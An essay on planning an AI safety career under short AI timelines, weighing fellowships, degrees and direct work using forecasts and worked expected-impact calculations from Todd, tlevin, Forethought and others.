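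Chughtai's story is one example of the route working, but it isn't evidence of how often it works, because people who left a PhD and never found a job in AI safety are unlikely to appear in a career guide. He had also done well enough in mathematics to get the PhD offer, and nobody knows where he would be if he had stayed. Several years later he applied for PhDs again, this time in machine learning, so he hadn't given up on them.

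### How often people succeed

80,000 Hours has published little that would answer this. Its *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* names impressive employers of people it has advised, including DeepMind, Anthropic and the US government, but doesn't give the share of advisees who found such jobs. When the research analyst Ajeya Cotra asked people behind some of its best success stories what they would have done without its help, some gave 80,000 Hours much less credit than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that its 2018 evaluation of its influence had overstated its effect on the career changes it tracked by a factor of two. In September 2026, *AI Uplift for Careers* (Addison, Luca and colleagues, 2026) announced free career advice from an AI with no application required, which makes advice easier to get but doesn't create more jobs.

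Fellowships publish better figures. MATS, a 12-week research programme that is one of the best-known ways into AI safety, accepts about 4–7% of applicants. It reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. But it selects people who already look promising, so many of them might have found such work anyway. MATS has also surveyed its alumni about how much the programme helped, though it warns that the 123 who replied are disproportionately engaged and successful, and that their opinions aren't a controlled estimate of its effect.

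Other programmes are easier to enter. SPAR, which matches applicants with research mentors, has an acceptance rate of around 18%, according to yeedrag's *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025). Every project initially rejected yeedrag, who got in only after two mentors asked what had happened. yeedrag also spent 22 hours applying to MATS and didn't get an offer. That one application took longer than the low end of Todd's 20–200 hours of reading and meeting people, so applications can add a lot of time to his route.

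## Do short AI timelines mean you should start direct work now?

Todd thinks most people shouldn't act as if nothing after the next three years matters, even if AI could transform the world within a few years. In his May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed the concern that spending two of those years on a degree would be a waste.

### Todd's three scenarios

Todd's scenarios differ in how soon AI can do the research that improves AI. He focuses on this milestone, automated AI R&D, because it could start a feedback loop. He estimates that each leading company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers on today's chips.

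In the first scenario, the leading companies build an automated researcher within a couple of years, as people there expect, and AGI follows, perhaps between 2028 and 2030. In the second, those people have underestimated bottlenecks such as the supply of computing power, and the automated researcher arrives in the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop producing much improvement, more computing power becomes too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

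Some people argue for planning around the first scenario whatever its probability, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would make more difference. If it doesn't happen, people who planned for it can still do something else. But many people can't do much that soon. A student who has just started college might not have graduated by 2029. Todd guesses that someone who has spent ten years working their way up to an influential government job can help perhaps 10 or 100 times as much as a fresh graduate. The student might therefore do more good by preparing for the second scenario, even at the risk of being too late.

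Todd's compromise is to plan for a date a little later than the shortest scenario. A person's ability to help rises over time, while leverage (how much a given amount of effort changes the outcome) falls as more people join the field. He says the best year is where the two curves cross.

That is a mistake. Expected impact depends on ability times leverage, weighted by the scenario's probability, so the best year is the one where this product is highest. The table uses invented numbers to show the difference.

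| Automated AI R&D arrives | Probability | Leverage | Student's ability | Student's product | Senior official's ability | Official's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 9.0 |
| 2031 | 30% | 1.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 12 | 5.4 |
| 2035 | 20% | 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 2045 | 20% | 0.33 | 20 | 1.3 | 15 | 1.0 |

The student's ability overtakes leverage between 2028 and 2031, but the product of the two is highest in 2035. Where the curves cross also depends on the units. Scoring ability as 10, 30, 100 and 200 would mean they never cross, though the student's prospects would be the same.

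Todd's practical advice still holds after the correction. The official has little left to gain from preparation and should concentrate on 2028, while the student should look further ahead. How much further depends on how fast the student improves. Someone whose ability grows tenfold in a decade roughly triples it in five years, which is barely enough to offset a threefold fall in leverage over the same period. Todd's range of 10 to 100 also applies to someone who reached an influential post. Many people spend ten years in government without getting one, and a student should average over those outcomes too.

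### Forecasts in late 2026

In the interview, Todd reported that some of the forecasters with the best records saw a 10% chance of automated AI R&D during 2026. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Several prominent forecasts have become shorter since then, largely because of a report METR published in November. METR measures how close AI is to automating AI research, and its report investigated how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much.

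In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They now all think that an AI researcher that a company would rather keep than the best human team working without AI will probably arrive in 2027. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

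Other forecasts are in a similar range. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

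The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, gives more than 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

These forecasts concern different milestones, so their dates aren't directly comparable. The short ones are also less independent than they seem. Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as their biggest source, and Jurkovic also relies on it. But the report covers one company, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Many of the forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

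Still, recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own and other people's predictions. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that allowing 6 to 18 months for what they promised in six months would have worked well.

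A large change in the probabilities can change the answer. If the student in the table put 60% on 2028, 20% on 2031 and 10% on each of the two later dates, 2028 would become the best single year, with a product of 1.8. But the products for the three dates after 2028 would still add up to about 2.6. Any plan the student chooses will have some effect in every scenario, so it is better to compare the totals for whole plans than to pick a year.

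### Should you do a two-year master's?

A post by tlevin on the blog Multiplier makes this comparison for a master's in public policy, using illustrative numbers. The degree runs from January 2027 to December 2028. The post assumes that the graduate has 40% more impact per year than someone who went straight into an entry-level policy job, and that this advantage disappears after 2036, when the rest of their CV matters more.

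Suppose first that transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, tlevin's example of a median forecast. The person who starts work has seven years of impact before then. The student works for only five years but has 1.4 times the impact in each, which also adds up to seven, so the two options tie.

But a milestone is as likely to come after its median forecast date as before it. tlevin also argues that it's more important to forecast when people will make the most important decisions about AI than when AI will reach some level of ability. Some of those decisions come before the key milestones, and others come after, when people decide how to use what they have built. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose forecasts tlevin roughly follows, gave a 50% chance of full automation of AI R&D by March 2031, but put 60% of the importance of these decisions in 2033 or later.

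| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

With the unadjusted shares, the person who starts work scores 60 points by the end of 2036. The student misses the first 15 points but gets 1.4 times the next 45, which is 63. They do equally well after 2036, so the student ends up slightly ahead.

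Accounting for leverage reverses this result. tlevin thinks work counts for more if the important decisions come soon, because few people are working on the problem. The work is also easier to aim well, since we probably know which companies, techniques and political leaders will be involved. If work before 2029 has three times the leverage and work after 2036 has a third, the person who starts now scores about 87 and the student about 61.

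The threefold figure is weak, since tlevin adapted it from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question and says it could be totally wrong. But the comparison reverses once work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. At threefold, the degree would have to double the student's yearly impact to break even, and few master's degrees do that for someone who already has a policy job offer.

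The result is just as sensitive to the forecast. Even with no leverage adjustment, the degree becomes the worse option if the share of decision importance before 2029 rises from 15% to a little over 17%, with the increase taken from the following eight years. Anyone who finds the November forecasts even partly convincing would probably raise the share by at least that much.

Two other assumptions favour starting work. If the student instead kept up half their normal impact while studying, the scores at threefold leverage would be almost tied, at about 83 and 87. If the 40% advantage were permanent, the degree would win by 119 to 100 over the whole period without the leverage adjustment, but still lose by 79 to 100 with it.

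### When preparation multiplies impact by 25

A first-year university student used a simpler model in an online post and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The student compares getting into technical research as fast as possible with staying at university to build foundations. In this model, if timelines are short, rushing into research produces 5 units of impact and staying produces none. If timelines are medium, rushing produces 2 units and staying produces 50.

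If the two are equally likely, the sprint is worth 3.5 on average and staying is worth 25. Someone would have to be about 91% sure of short timelines for the sprint to be the better choice. Preparation therefore seems a safe choice even under the November forecasts.

However, the result depends on the student's made-up figure of 50, which implies that preparation multiplies impact in the medium scenario by 25. If staying at university produced 10 units in that scenario, the sprint would be better once the chance of short timelines passed 62%. If it produced 2.8 units (the sprinter's 2 plus tlevin's 40% gain), the sprint would be better above 14%.

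So the two models differ mainly in how much people gain from preparing. A 25-fold gain falls within Todd's range for a decade of unusually successful work in government, but is hard to believe for a degree alone. The student also assumes that the sprinter uses up their savings without building deep foundations, but a sprinter who learns on the job might be worth far more than 2 by the 2030s.

An 18-year-old may still be right to stay at university. They may have no research job to turn down, and if rushing into direct work would achieve almost nothing under short timelines, even a modest gain from staying is enough to justify it.

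### Leverage depends on the kind of work

The argument so far has assumed that people have the most leverage if timelines are short. Forethought, a research organisation, disputes that this is true for everyone. Its January 2026 note compares how much good a person could do if companies fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is.

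The note divides work into two kinds. The first aims to prevent AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. The value of this work is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Forethought estimates that this future would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very fast transition makes it more likely that a handful of people seize power. It estimates that the future would also be 55–90% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would probably have more influence by 2045.

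Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore favour the 2027 scenario only if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that one. Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers meet this condition if they already know the field well and can start immediately. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years. With more time, they could fund new organisations and perhaps pay for large amounts of AI labour, so Forethought recommends that they focus on scenarios closer to 2035.

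The second kind of work tries to make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing AI-enabled coups. It helps only in that case, which Forethought thinks is more likely on longer timelines. The note tentatively suggests that people doing this work focus on 2045.

The numbers behind this are very rough. Two of Forethought's researchers separately estimated the chance that, in the 2027 scenario, people with good enough values would end up with power, having avoided a takeover and several other disasters. One said 57% and the other 16%. Both thought the future looks best in the 2035 scenario, but they write that they could easily have put 2027 first on a different day. The distinction between kinds of work is more useful than the figures. It means a graduate student working on how to prevent coups has a better reason to finish the degree than one working on takeover risk,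 if both could get good jobs now.

### If timelines turn out longer than expected

In a reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt gives another reason to start now. He expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if timelines turn out to be long, and thinks work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if they turn out to be short. If so, someone who plans for short timelines loses less by being wrong than someone who plans for long ones.

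Forethought partly agrees. Direct work for the 2027 scenario also builds a community of researchers who could move on to other problems later. But some work that pays off slowly has to start early. A politician who will be influential in 2035 may need to win a junior office first, and building AI safety research in China will probably take many years.

Greenblatt is also talking about the work itself, and a person's career might not transfer so well. In the student's model, raising the sprinter's impact under medium timelines from 2 to 25 would lower the break-even probability only from 91% to 83%, because the model's reward for preparing is so large. Good transfer therefore helps most when preparation adds only a modest amount, as with the master's. A degree also has some flexibility. tlevin points out that it is still useful if the important decisions come after 2029, whereas researchers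 planning for a distant future have to guess what AI will look like by then.

Students can sometimes make the decision easier to reverse by taking a leave of absence. They can try direct work for a year or two and return if it goes badly, which is much less risky than dropping out. tlevin, for example, is on a four-year leave from a master's and probably won't go back.

### Spreading people across timelines

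A whole field can prepare for every scenario, even though one person can't. If everyone works on the shortest timelines, that work is no longer neglected and loses some of the leverage that made it attractive. One possible split, based on tlevin's adjusted shares, is to aim 44% of effort at the years before 2029 and the rest at later periods. tlevin isn't sure that the AI safety field is far from this split already.

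Jurkovic thinks you should, at least if you are one of the people in nontechnical jobs, most of whom are pursuing plans unlikely to pay off within 6 to 12 months. He wants them to press AI companies to slow down or pause, or to lobby California for a pause, and Washington too if there is a major AI incident. A successful campaign would also lengthen timelines and make other people's training more valuable. Ord has the opposite worry, that the field is neglecting projects that take five years or more.

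Both could be right about different people. An experienced lobbyist who knows California politics can start on Jurkovic's plan now and will gain little from another degree. A first-year student would probably add much less to that campaign, and could be far more useful in 2033. This division of labour fails if experienced people use it as a reason to keep preparing. For example, a 35-year-old policy expert might start a PhD because somebody has to plan for the 2040s. A student could do that job instead, but couldn't do the urgent work the expert would be leaving.
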